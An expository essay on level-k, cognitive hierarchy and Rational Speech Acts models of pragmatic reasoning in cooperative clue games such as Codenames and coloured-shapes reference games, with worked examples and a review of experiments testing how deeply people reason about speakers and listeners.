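# Level-k and recursive pragmatic reasoning in cooperative clue-giving games

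## Clue-giving games and levels of reasoning

In a cooperative clue-giving game, one player knows something that a partner needs and may pass it on only through a very restricted signal. In the word game Password, the signal is one word that hints at another. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, the signal is a short hint about a colour or a number. In the board game Codenames, it is a word and a number. The partners win or lose together, so they have no reason to mislead each other.

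These games are hard because the clue is too short to make its meaning clear on its own. Suppose a speaker (the player who gives the clue) wants a listener (the player who acts on it) to pick out two particular words from a board of 25. No English word means exactly one of the 300 possible pairs, so the speaker has to predict how the listener will read a clue, and the listener does better by asking why the speaker chose this clue over some other. Each is trying to predict someone who is trying to predict them. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how computer agents predict one another, call this kind of modelling a key requirement for collaboration when the partners have no agreed way to communicate. Players in clue-giving games do share a language, but the rules let them use very little of it.

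Level-k models limit recursive reasoning about a partner to a fixed depth. A level-0 player does not model the partner. A level-1 player responds to an assumed level-0 partner, a level-2 player to an assumed level-1 partner, and so on. Economists built these models for laboratory games, most of which do not involve clues, so applying them to clue-giving games requires some care.

### The rules of Codenames

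Codenames, designed by Vlaada Chvátil, is a full-scale example of the problem. Two teams play with 25 words laid out in a five-by-five grid, and each team has one speaker, called the spymaster. Only the spymasters see the key card, which assigns each word to a category: nine agents for the starting team, eight for the other team, seven innocent bystanders and one assassin.

On each turn the spymaster gives one word and the number of words on the grid it is meant to cover, such as "weather: 2". The listeners then point to words one at a time. They may continue after each correct word, up to a total of one guess more than the number. Pointing to a bystander or an enemy agent ends the turn, and pointing to the assassin loses the game immediately. The first team to find all its agents wins.

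A clue that covers more words saves turns but makes a wrong guess more likely, and some wrong guesses are far worse than others. A spymaster may reasonably reject the clue that best fits the targets because it also slightly fits the assassin.

Codenames: Duet, a fully cooperative edition, drops the rival team. The two sides see opposite faces of the key card and take turns giving clues. Each face shows nine agents for the partner to find and three assassins for the partner to avoid. Together, the two sides have nine turns to find 15 agents, or up to eleven in an easier version.

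### The two-thirds game

The standard illustration of level-k reasoning is a guessing contest. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Suppose level-0 players choose at random, so that their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that and names two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player expects a room full of 33.3s and names 22.2, a level-3 player names 14.8, and the sequence creeps towards zero. Each of these players chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what they assume the others will do. (Strictly, a player's own number shifts the average a little. The usual calculation ignores this.)

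Standard game theory also gives zero as the answer. If everyone names zero, nobody gains by changing, and no other number has that property. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which every player's choice is a best response to what the others actually do.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the contest with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. In the two-thirds sessions, the first-round average was about 37 and nobody chose zero. In both these sessions and others that used one-half as the fraction, almost half of the first choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, with few in the gap between them, and only 6 to 10 percent of people went to level 3 or beyond. The winning number in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to one who stopped at level 2, because deeper reasoning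 helps only when it goes one step further than everybody else's.

Guesses fell over four rounds, as theory predicts, even though people did not reason more deeply. The most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at about two steps. Nagel's simpler explanation is that people adjusted downwards after guessing too high and upwards after guessing too low.

The spikes at 33 and 22 fit level-k theory, but Collins warns in the textbook chapter *Level-k thinking* that data can match a theory without showing how players actually reasoned. Players might instead rule out numbers that can never win (anything above 66.7), then rule out those that can't win once the first set is gone, and so on for a round or two before guessing the middle of what remains. In Nagel's game, this gives the same numbers as level-k reasoning.

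Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, describes an experiment with Miguel Costa-Gomes that distinguishes between the two. The 88 people in its main treatment played 16 two-person guessing games without feedback, and each player in a game had a separate target and separate limits. In at least seven games, 43 people guessed exactly the number that one rule prescribes: 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. Each game allowed hundreds of different guesses, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Essentially nobody was eliminating hopeless numbers round by round. These exact matches are much stronger evidence than the spikes, although half the sample did not fit any rule this closely.

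### How many steps people take

In the level-k model, a level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is odd because some people plainly aren't. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes an alternative, the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

They assume that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where the single parameter τ is the average number of reasoning steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below and overlooks anyone at the same level or higher. The player therefore believes that the probability of meeting someone at a lower level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) through f(k−1).

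With τ at 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player in the two-thirds game therefore expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to name 33.3. The expected overall average is 40, so the best response is 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the simple level-k model. Level 3 names 23.9, compared with 14.8. The guesses get closer together as the levels rise because each new level believes nearly the same thing as the last. Camerer and his co-authors see this as an advantage, since beliefs become more accurate at higher levels, whereas in the simple model they become less accurate. Crawford prefers the simple model, which he finds easier to work with and at least as consistent with the evidence.

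Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games and got a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. In 24 sets of data from guessing contests, the mean was 1.61 and the median 1.30. They suggested 1.5 as a default for predicting new games. Estimates varied widely between groups, with 3.7 for game theorists and roughly zero for students at a community college.

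Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, re-analysed nine published data sets and estimated the same parameter at between 0.51 and 0.59. An average of 1.5 implies that about 22 percent of people are level 0, while 0.55 implies about 58 percent, and it is hard to believe that most adults in a laboratory choose without considering the other player.

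Part of the trouble may be that players above level 0 never make mistakes in this version of the cognitive hierarchy, so the model can explain a mistake only by classifying the player as level 0. The models that predicted best in Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison combined limited depth of reasoning with noisy choice, in which players are more likely to choose better actions and a precision parameter sets how much more likely. The rationality parameter (alpha) plays the same role for clues in the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, a probabilistic model in which speakers and listeners reason recursively about each other. I would not rely on either figure for τ.

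Most of this evidence comes from games without a shared goal. In the guessing contests, one player wins at everyone else's expense, and the other games that Camerer and colleagues fitted are mainly abstract payoff tables and contests over entering a crowded market. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) conclude in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict behavior better than equilibrium does the first time people play a game. That conclusion is less secure for games in which everyone gains by matching.

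Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, studied games of this sort. Players chose an effort from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own effort and on the lowest or the median effort in the group. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and players earn the most when everyone chooses 7. A model in which players aim for that outcome, with some noise, usually fitted their first choices better than the level-k or cognitive hierarchy models did.

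Team reasoning could explain this. In that theory, players ask "what should we do?" and then do their part, without first predicting what their partner will do. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared team reasoning with the cognitive hierarchy in two coordination experiments. One result strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the hierarchy. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, later found choices that did not fit best responses to random play. So models with levels of reasoning may not fit some cooperative games, or may fit only some players.

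A second difference between clue games and guessing contests is that the listener has to infer what the speaker knows from a signal. Signalling games share this feature, and Camerer and his co-authors mention unpublished data on them in which the average depth of reasoning was below 1. They suspect that reading intentions from a signal takes up working memory that players would otherwise use for another step of reasoning.

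### From numbers to clues

Random choice is a poor level 0 for word clues. A clue drawn at random from the dictionary carries no information, so a level-1 listener who knows the speaker chose it that way can only guess. In Hanabi, by contrast, the rules require every hint to be true, so even a random hint gives the listener some information. A level-0 player in a word game needs to use language in the ordinary way while ignoring the partner, so a model needs some measure of how strongly words are associated.

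Association strength is such a measure, and it represents how readily one word brings another to mind. It can be estimated from free association, in which researchers give people a word and record the first few words that occur to them. It can also be estimated from a word embedding, which represents each word as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. A computer places the words according to which other words appear near them in large amounts of text, so related words end up close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two words' vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is near 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Kumar, Garg and Hawkins (2021), in *Contextual Flexibility Guides Communication in a Cooperative Language Game*, used both sources to model a simplified Codenames. A slightly adapted example from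 that paper illustrates the levels of reasoning.

The board holds LION, TIGER and SNAKE, and the speaker must point to two of them with one word. Suppose only three clues are available, with these association strengths:

| Clue | LION | TIGER | SNAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| striped | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A clue's score for a pair of targets is the product of its strengths of association with each target. When the targets are LION and TIGER, a level-0 speaker looks only at those two words and says "dangerous", which scores 0.49, rather than "cat", which scores 0.36.

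A literal, or level-0, listener goes only by association. On hearing "dangerous", this listener finds all three pairs tied at 0.49 and picks the right one a third of the time. On hearing "cat", the listener picks LION and TIGER every time. A pragmatic, or level-1, speaker models the literal listener and therefore says "cat".

A level-2 pragmatic listener models that speaker. On hearing "dangerous", the listener reasons that a speaker who wanted the two cats would have said "cat", so SNAKE must be one of the targets. The other is LION, since a speaker who wanted TIGER and SNAKE would have said "striped".

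If all three pairs are equally likely to be the targets, the level-1 speaker and the literal listener succeed seven times in nine, failing only on some of the LION-SNAKE rounds. The level-1 speaker and the level-2 listener never fail. But a level-0 speaker says "dangerous" for every pair, and the level-2 listener, wrongly assuming that the speaker chose this clue over others, always answers LION and SNAKE. When the targets are LION and TIGER, the level-2 listener is therefore always wrong, while the literal listener would be right a third of the time.

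This ladder starts from a literal listener. A ladder can also start from the level-0 speaker, with a level-1 listener who responds to that speaker and a level-2 speaker who responds to that listener. On the same board, the level-0 speaker says "dangerous" whatever the targets are, so the level-1 listener learns nothing from that clue. The level-0 speaker would never say "cat", so the model needs an extra rule for how the listener interprets it.

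A small change to level 0 fixes this: the speaker chooses clues in proportion to their scores instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. When this speaker says "cat," the intended words are LION and TIGER about 70 percent of the time. "Striped" is meant for TIGER and SNAKE about as often, and "dangerous" is most often meant for LION and SNAKE, at 42 percent. A level-1 listener now interprets all three clues exactly as the level-2 listener did on the other ladder.

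The choice of level 0 also matters when modelling real players, and Crawford calls it the main issue in defining a level-k model. His example is a hide-and-seek game with four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A, A. In equilibrium, hiders and seekers should each pick every box a quarter of the time, but 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers chose the third box. If level-0 players choose at random, every higher level reproduces the equilibrium. If they instead favour the boxes that stand out, the B and the two ends, a population spread over levels 1 to 4 produces the observed pattern.

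But that level 0 was an assumption about what stands out. Wolff (2017) measured what stands out in four experiments, and when any of these measurements was used as level 0, the model no longer explained how people hid and sought. A modified version fit the hide-and-seek data but failed on a game in which players try to avoid matching. Word games have an advantage here because researchers can measure level 0 with free-association data collected separately from the game they want to explain.

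### Labels for the levels

Researchers in different fields number the levels of reasoning differently, and the most confusing label is "L1". In economics, the L stands for level, and L1 is a level-1 player. In work on RSA, the L stands for listener, and L1 is the pragmatic listener who responds to the speaker S1. If the literal listener is level 0, this pragmatic listener is level 2.

| Level | Player | Economics | RSA | Codenames variant of Kumar and colleagues | Hanabi |
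|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Literal listener | L0 | L0 | G0 | level 0, random legal moves |
| 1 | Speaker who responds to the literal listener | L1 | S1 | S1 | level 1 |
| 2 | Listener who responds to that speaker | L2 | L1 | G1 | level 2 |
| 3 | Speaker who responds to that listener | L3 | S2 | none | level 3 |

The G stands for guesser. Kumar and colleagues also describe a "target-only" speaker, who ignores the other words on the board. This is the level-0 speaker in the example. People who write Codenames programs often call the speaker a codemaster. A codemaster program is at level 1 if it picks its clue by assuming the guesser will choose the words nearest to it. In Hanabi, every player both gives hints and plays cards, so a single level number covers both roles.

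## The coloured-shapes game and the Rational Speech Acts model

On the LION, TIGER and SNAKE board, a literal listener needed a table of association strengths. Coloured shapes make level 0 simpler, because "blue" either fits an object or it doesn't. A literal listener who hears "blue" guesses among the blue objects.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, recruited 745 people online and showed each person one display of three objects. Every object had a colour (red, blue or green), a shape (circle, square or cloud) and a texture (solid, striped or polka-dot). Two of these features varied within a display and the third stayed the same. Of the participants, 206 saw one object marked as the target and bet on which word, such as "blue" or "circle", a speaker would use for it. Another 263 acted as listeners, reading one word and dividing a bet of 100 among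 the three objects.

The remaining 276 participants read that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on the objects anyway. Their bets measure salience, meaning how likely people think an object is to come up when they don't yet have a usable clue. All participants imagined someone talking to them instead of having a live partner, and each made only one judgement, so they couldn't learn how a partner thinks.

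### The equations

Write r for an object, w for a word and |w| for the number of objects on display that the word fits. The literal listener spreads probability evenly over those objects:

L0(r | w) = 1/|w| if w fits r, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the target:

S1(w | r) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(r | w) − C(w)]).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each word is its right-hand side divided by the total for all words. C(w) is the cost of the word, which could be higher for a long or unusual one. When the rationality parameter α is zero, the speaker picks a true word at random, and as α grows, the speaker comes closer to always picking the best one.

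Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and gave all words the same cost. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, so the speaker uses each true word in proportion to 1/|w|. A word that fits one object is twice as likely as a word that fits two.

The pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the object with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

L1(r | w) = S1(w | r) P(r) / Σ S1(w | r′) P(r′),

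where the sum runs over all the objects r′ on display. P(r) is the prior probability that the speaker would refer to object r, and Frank and Goodman took it from the salience bets. Further rounds repeat the last two steps, with a speaker S2 who responds to L1, a listener L2 who responds to S2, and so on. The subscripts count rounds, so L2 is a level-4 listener.

### Three objects and one word

Suppose the display holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally salient, with α = 1 and no utterance costs. The speaker says "blue".

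On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three, because "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" and "square" equally often, because each fits two objects. The pragmatic listener compares how often each speaker says "blue", 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, and gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

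In the second round, a listener who hears "blue" picks the blue circle with probability 0.4, and one who hears "circle" picks it with probability 1. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore says "blue" with probability 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. The next listener, on hearing "blue", assigns the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.286) = 0.636.

| Listener who hears "blue" | Blue square | Blue circle |
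|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After one round | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After two rounds | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| After three rounds | 0.652 | 0.348 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The distance to 2/3 roughly halves with each round. The listener never becomes certain, because even in the limit a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a quarter of the time.

A higher α strengthens the inference. The first round gives 0.714 when α is 2 and 0.895 when α is 4. Word costs can remove the inference altogether. If "circle" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), the other words have no cost and α is 1, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" half the time. The listener's probability then returns to 0.5, because hearing "blue" is informative only if the speaker would probably have preferred another word for the blue circle.

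### Exact best response

The iterated best response model, which Franke and Jäger developed in 2011, uses the same idea without the noise. *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (Degen and Franke, 2012) gives the rules for games of this kind. A speaker considers the words that a listener one level down might take to mean the target, and chooses the one that this listener would apply to the fewest objects. A listener considers the objects for which a speaker one level down might use the word, and chooses the one for which that speaker has the fewest options. Players who find no suitable option fall back on literal meaning, and break ties at random.

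In the shapes example, the level-1 speaker who means the blue circle always says "circle". "Blue" can then only mean the blue square, so the probability of the blue square given "blue" reaches 1 after a single round.

Reasoning that starts from a level-0 speaker takes more steps to work out which object "blue" refers to. This speaker picks a true word at random, so it says "blue" half the time for either blue object. A level-1 listener responding to this speaker learns no more than the literal listener does. The level-2 speaker says "circle" for the blue circle, so the level-3 listener is the first to be sure that "blue" refers to the blue square.

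In both RSA and level-k models, therefore, each player reasons about a partner one step below, but the models differ in how strongly the player responds to that partner. A level-k speaker always chooses the better word, even when its advantage is small, whereas an RSA speaker is only more likely to choose it. The RSA listener allows for this, so the uncertainty carries over into every later step of reasoning.

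RSA and level-k models also describe groups of people differently. Suppose 60 percent of listeners pick the blue square. RSA with α = 1 gives every listener the same 0.6 probability of picking it. A level-k model could instead assume that 20 percent of listeners are at level 2 and always pick the square, while the other 80 percent are literal listeners who guess and pick it half the time. Both give the same group average, so telling them apart takes many choices from each person.

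In the blog post *RSA vs IBR*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the iterated best response listener on other grounds, arguing that someone who is only two-thirds sure of what a speaker meant has no reason to adopt that interpretation outright. An RSA listener ends up two-thirds sure, which makes more sense in ordinary conversation.

I think the objection is weaker for clue-giving games, where the listener has to point at something. If only a correct choice wins, a listener who is 60 percent sure the speaker means the blue square should point at it every time. To predict that only 60 percent of people do so, a modeller must also assume that people choose in proportion to their beliefs. Frank and Goodman asked for bets, which are closer to beliefs, but many later experiments asked for a single choice.

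Real players don't behave like exact best responders either. Degen and Franke gave listeners a series of displays that only a player at level 2 or above can solve. According to the model, each listener should pick the right object either about half the time or always. Most fell in between, and only one picked the right object every time.

### What deeper recursion optimises

It is natural to assume that each further round of RSA reasoning improves communication, as it does in the shapes example. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that this need not happen. They showed that the recursion never lowers a different quantity:

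G = H + α × E[V].

E[V] is the expected utility, the average of log L(r | w) − C(w) over the objects and the speaker's words. It is highest when the listener always identifies the target and the word cost C(w) is zero. H is the entropy of the speaker's choice, which measures how unpredictable the word is to someone who already knows the target. It is zero if the speaker always uses the same word for a given object, and high if the speaker picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, since choosing words precisely takes work.

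In the shapes example, this explains why the listener's probability stops at 2/3 when α is 1. A speaker who always says "circle" for the blue circle and "green" for the green square is always understood, so the expected utility is 0. The entropy is 0.23 (in natural-log units), so G is also 0.23. The speaker that the recursion approaches is sometimes misunderstood and has an expected utility of −0.32, but an entropy of 0.61 gives this speaker a higher G of 0.29. When α is 2, expected utility counts twice as much, so the clear speaker has the higher G and the listener's probability rises from 0.714 to 0.869 to 0.967 and on towards 1.

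In each round, the listener's update never lowers expected utility, but the speaker's update can, because the speaker balances clarity against entropy.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the best solution to the trade-off changes at α = 1 when there are as many words as objects, all objects are equally likely, and every word fits every object at least slightly. Below 1, the best solution is for the speaker to choose words at random, and above 1 it is perfect communication. In one of their simulations, expected utility fell with each round at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2. The shapes display has four words for three objects, and some words don't fit some objects at all, so this result doesn't apply to it exactly.

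They then compared the model with people's choices in an earlier experiment by Vogel and colleagues, where the objects wore combinations of hats, glasses and moustaches. The fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The best version used α = 0.9 and a single round, and had a correlation of 0.98.

This result is weak evidence that people stop after one round, because the best-fitting number of rounds depends heavily on the equation. Zaslavsky and colleagues also tested a model in which the speaker favours words that are common overall. It fitted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.97, but its best version used five rounds, which would make the listener level 10. People playing an online game almost certainly don't reason ten levels deep, so the best-fitting number of rounds is a poor measure of how people think.

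### What the 0.99 correlation measures

In the 2012 experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at 0.99. The salience bets alone hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19). Some of the listeners' questions were trivial, though, because if only one object is blue, everyone who hears "blue" bets on it, and any sensible model predicts this. When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

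Nine years later, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, re-examined the displays. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object. In about 40 percent, reasoning could not separate the remaining candidates. Reasoning about the speaker could help in the other quarter or so, but it could single out one object, as it does in the shapes example, in only 17 percent of all the items. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, use a stricter count and find one display in twelve.

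In the other 8 percent or so, reasoning only narrows the choice. Suppose the display holds two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so the speaker more likely meant a boot, but the listener can't tell which one.

Unlike Frank and Goodman, Sikos and colleagues compared RSA with a model that leaves out the speaker. Their baseline, which amounts to RSA with α at zero, is a literal listener with a salience prior. This listener discards the objects that the word doesn't fit and chooses among the rest according to how much they stand out.

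### Three experiments with a literal baseline

Experiment 1 was a close replication with a wider range of displays. Sikos and colleagues analysed responses from 3,374 people after excluding about a quarter of their recruits, mostly for not being native or fluent speakers of English. Each person did one trial as a speaker, a listener or a judge of salience, with an imaginary partner called Robert. The objects were fish, boots, tables and mitts in four muted colours, chosen so that colour would not dominate. RSA and the baseline made different predictions for eight of the 24 combinations of display and word. People made a single choice instead of placing bets.

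The speakers behaved much as RSA predicts, with a correlation of 0.93. For the listeners, RSA did worse than the baseline, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.89, a small but significant difference. With predictions of 0 and 100 excluded, the listener correlations were 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the baseline.

The listeners were guessing on the displays where reasoning could have identified the intended object. When shown a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 49 percent of those who heard "blue" chose the blue boot, as did 46 percent of those who heard "boot".

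The listeners ignored useful information in the speakers' choice of words. Speakers who meant the blue mitt said "mitt" 94 percent of the time, and speakers who meant the green boot said "green" 90 percent of the time. Speakers who meant the blue boot said "blue" 32 percent of the time and "boot" 68 percent. The three objects were about equally salient, so a listener who knew these frequencies would put the probability of the blue boot at 0.84 on hearing "blue" and 0.87 on hearing "boot". The speakers behaved like RSA speakers with α between 3 and 4, but the listeners responded as if α were zero.

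The displays where reasoning could only narrow the choice show how RSA can fit well without any pragmatic reasoning. When a display contained two blue boots and a blue mitt, 69 percent of the salience judges picked the mitt because it was the odd one out. With those figures as the prior, the literal baseline gives the mitt 69 percent when the clue is "blue". RSA lowers this to 58 percent, since a speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", but 79 percent of listeners chose the mitt. RSA still correlated with choices on these displays at 0.92, but only because the prior outweighed the reasoning about the speaker.

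Experiment 2 concentrated on displays that listeners could solve by reasoning. Qing and Franke had run a similar test in 2015 with geometric shapes, and 64 percent of their listeners chose the right object after a colour word but only 35 percent after a shape word. Sikos and colleagues wanted to know whether the type of object or its salience explained why these results differed from those of their first experiment. They tested 960 listeners and 480 salience judges on 48 balanced displays, half with circles and squares and half with boots and mitts.

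The type of object made no reliable difference. With boots and mitts, 64 percent of listeners chose the right object after a colour word and 45 percent after a shape word, with chance at 50 percent. Over both types of object, RSA did better than the baseline on colour words (0.40 against 0.26) and worse on shape words (0.22 against 0.30). The two did equally well over all the data.

Experiment 3 used a story to motivate listeners. A supervillain had planted a bomb in the city, and the listener had to follow a one-word message from a member of the bomb squad to disarm it. The 405 listeners and 406 salience judges saw the eight combinations on which the models disagree. People rated the task as more engaging than the plain version (87.6 against 81.4 out of 100), but they didn't reason much better. After a colour word, 61 percent chose the right object, compared with 37 percent after a shape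 word. On the displays where reasoning could only narrow the choice, between 73 and 88 percent still chose the odd one out. Overall, the correlations were 0.81 for the baseline and 0.80 for RSA.

Neither model easily explains the gap between colour and shape words. Sikos and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a noun, so an adjective on its own surprises them and makes them think about why the speaker chose it. Speakers did prefer nouns when both words were equally informative. But adding this preference to RSA would not produce the gap, because "blue" and "boot" are about equally useful clues given how often speakers actually used each word.

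The salience judges knew that a speaker was trying to pick out an object, so their choices may already include some reasoning about speakers, which would make the baseline less literal than it sounds. Sikos and colleagues argue that if RSA does worse than the baseline at α = 1, it must do worse at any higher value. This seems likely, but a correlation need not fall steadily as α rises, and they did not fit α to the data. These caveats do not restore the original conclusion, because listeners who chose at random on the displays that RSA was designed for were not using RSA, whatever the correlation over the whole set.

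### One model for everyone or several types

Because Sikos and colleagues had only one choice from each person, they could not tell whether everybody reasons a little or a few people reason a lot. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, had already collected the data to separate these possibilities. They ran one experiment with 60 listeners and another with 60 speakers, gave each person 66 trials, and excluded the 15 percent of each group who made the most errors.

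The objects were robots and monsters wearing scarves or coloured hats. Players could mention only four features: green monster, purple monster, red hat and blue hat. They had no message for "robot" or "scarf", which made some inferences easier than others.

In an easy display, a robot and a green monster both wear red hats, and the message is "red hat". Speakers who mean the robot can't say anything else, while those who mean the monster could also say "green monster". Even a listener who assumes that speakers pick true messages at random should therefore choose the robot. Franke and Degen call this level-1 player an exhaustive listener.

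In a hard display, there is a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat and a robot in a red hat, and the message is "green monster". Each monster could also be described by its hat, so a random speaker would be equally likely to say "green monster" for either. To infer that the message means the first monster, the listener has to notice that "blue hat" would have identified the second, while "red hat" would not have identified the first. That takes a level-2 listener, as the blue square does. Speakers also face hard displays, which only a level-2 speaker can solve.

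Listeners chose the right object 77 percent of the time on easy displays and 57 percent on hard ones. Speakers chose the right message 82 percent and 53 percent of the time. The predictions of a single RSA model for everyone, with its noise settings fitted to the data, had a correlation of 0.997 with the group averages.

Franke and Degen then fitted a model in which each person has a fixed level of 0, 1 or 2 and the data determine how common each level is. They estimated these shares:

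| Level | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 | 84% | 56% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |

The standard RSA model puts speakers at level 1 and listeners at level 2. This fits the speakers fairly well but the listeners badly, since most of them were at level 1 or 0. The listeners' average level, about 0.8, is well below the 1.5 steps that Camerer and colleagues suggested for games between people with no shared goal, although the model here capped levels at 2.

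A mixture of types can fit almost any data, so Franke and Degen compared the models with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalise needless flexibility. For speakers, the Bayes factor was about 4 to 1 in favour of a population with 95 percent at level 1 over the open mixture, but about 250 to 1 in favour of the mixture over a population with 99 percent at level 1. For listeners, it was about 36 billion to 1 in favour of the mixture over a population with 95 percent at level 2.

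So a model could correlate at 0.997 with the group averages while describing only about one listener in seven. This counts more strongly against RSA as an account of individual listeners than the baseline's narrow win in Experiment 1, because it rests on many choices from each person. However, Franke and Degen's level-2 listener also relies on measured salience.

The exact shares are less certain. Mayn and Demberg later tested 254 listeners with plain shapes and colours, to avoid some biases in the monster pictures. According to Duff and colleagues, these listeners were correct on 72 percent of easy displays and 62 percent of hard ones. About 34 percent were classed as literal listeners, 26 percent as level 1 and 40 percent as level 2, and the types were less distinct than in the earlier experiment. The level 2 share was almost three times as large after the change of pictures, so the shares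 can't be a fixed property of the population.

A person's score also doesn't reveal how they reached it. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) warns that people can do well without reasoning successfully. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Players' explanations of their choices showed that some, on hearing "red", deliberately picked the only object that wasn't red. They never chose the right answer, so a model based only on choices would treat their consistent strategy as repeated errors.

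### Playing the speaker first

Franke and Degen's listeners reasoned better than those in the one-trial experiments, but they also did more trials and played four practice rounds as speakers. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Speak before you listen*, separated the effect of doing more trials from the effect of practising as a speaker. They had 120 people do 18 trials as speakers and 24 as listeners, with half doing the speaker trials first. The results for listeners come from six critical trials, in which reasoning about the speaker could single out the right object.

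People who listened first showed no reliable preference for the right object on their first trials or over the whole block, so more trials as a listener did not help. People who had already played the speaker did better from the start, and over the whole block they reliably chose the right object after both colour words and shape words. Shape words had not led listeners to the right object in any of the same research group's earlier experiments.

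The model comparison gave similar results, although this time Sikos and colleagues put the speakers' actual word frequencies into RSA instead of calculating them from the equation. After people had played the speaker, RSA correlated with their first listening choices at 0.99, against 0.85 for the literal baseline. Among people who started as listeners, the two models did not differ reliably on the first choices. Over the full block, RSA had the higher correlation, 0.99 against 0.90, even though the proportion of pragmatic choices had not risen.

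Sikos and colleagues suspect that people who have had to choose an informative word better understand why someone else chose one. In support, they found that more informative speakers were also better listeners, but only among people who spoke first. That correlation was 0.20, and the test used 120 data points from 60 people. With 60 independent points, a correlation of that size would not be significant. The evidence for an effect of playing the speaker first is stronger.

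It also fits the earlier results. The speakers in all these studies chose informative words from the outset, so people evidently could work out which word would help a listener. But the listeners failed to imagine themselves in the speaker's place, and taking a turn as the speaker prompted some of them to do so.

### Replies and newer models

Sikos and colleagues point out that a 2016 manuscript by Frank, Goodman and three colleagues had already acknowledged that one-trial games remove much of the context that produces pragmatic inferences. When Frank's group looked only at the displays that reasoning can solve, they, like the critics, found little sign of such reasoning, and they proposed changes to the basic model.

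The evidence for RSA extends well beyond the coloured-shapes game. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review extensions in which listeners also reason about a speaker's goals and word use, which can account for hyperbole, irony, metaphor and vague words. Bohn et al. (2022) tested a related model of how 243 children aged three to five and 694 adults combine different sources of information to work out what a speaker means. It predicted people's choices better than simpler models in which people ignore one of the sources. The 2012 experiment lacked this kind of comparison with a baseline, but Bohn et al. used a different task, so their result doesn't show that listeners reason about speakers in the shapes game.

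Duff and colleagues give the most detailed recent defence. They accept that most listeners don't start out at level 2, but they don't conclude that people can't reason at that level. They think listeners try easy strategies first and move to more demanding ones when the easy ones fail.

They built this idea into ACT-R, a general computer model of how people carry out mental tasks. Their simulated listener has three strategies for interpreting a word such as "blue" in the shapes display. The simplest is to look for an object that the word fits, and "blue" fits two. The second is to look for an object that no other word fits, and there is none, because both blue objects also have a shape word. The third is to look for an object that no single word identifies. "Circle" fits only the blue circle, while "square" fits two objects, so the listener chooses the blue square.

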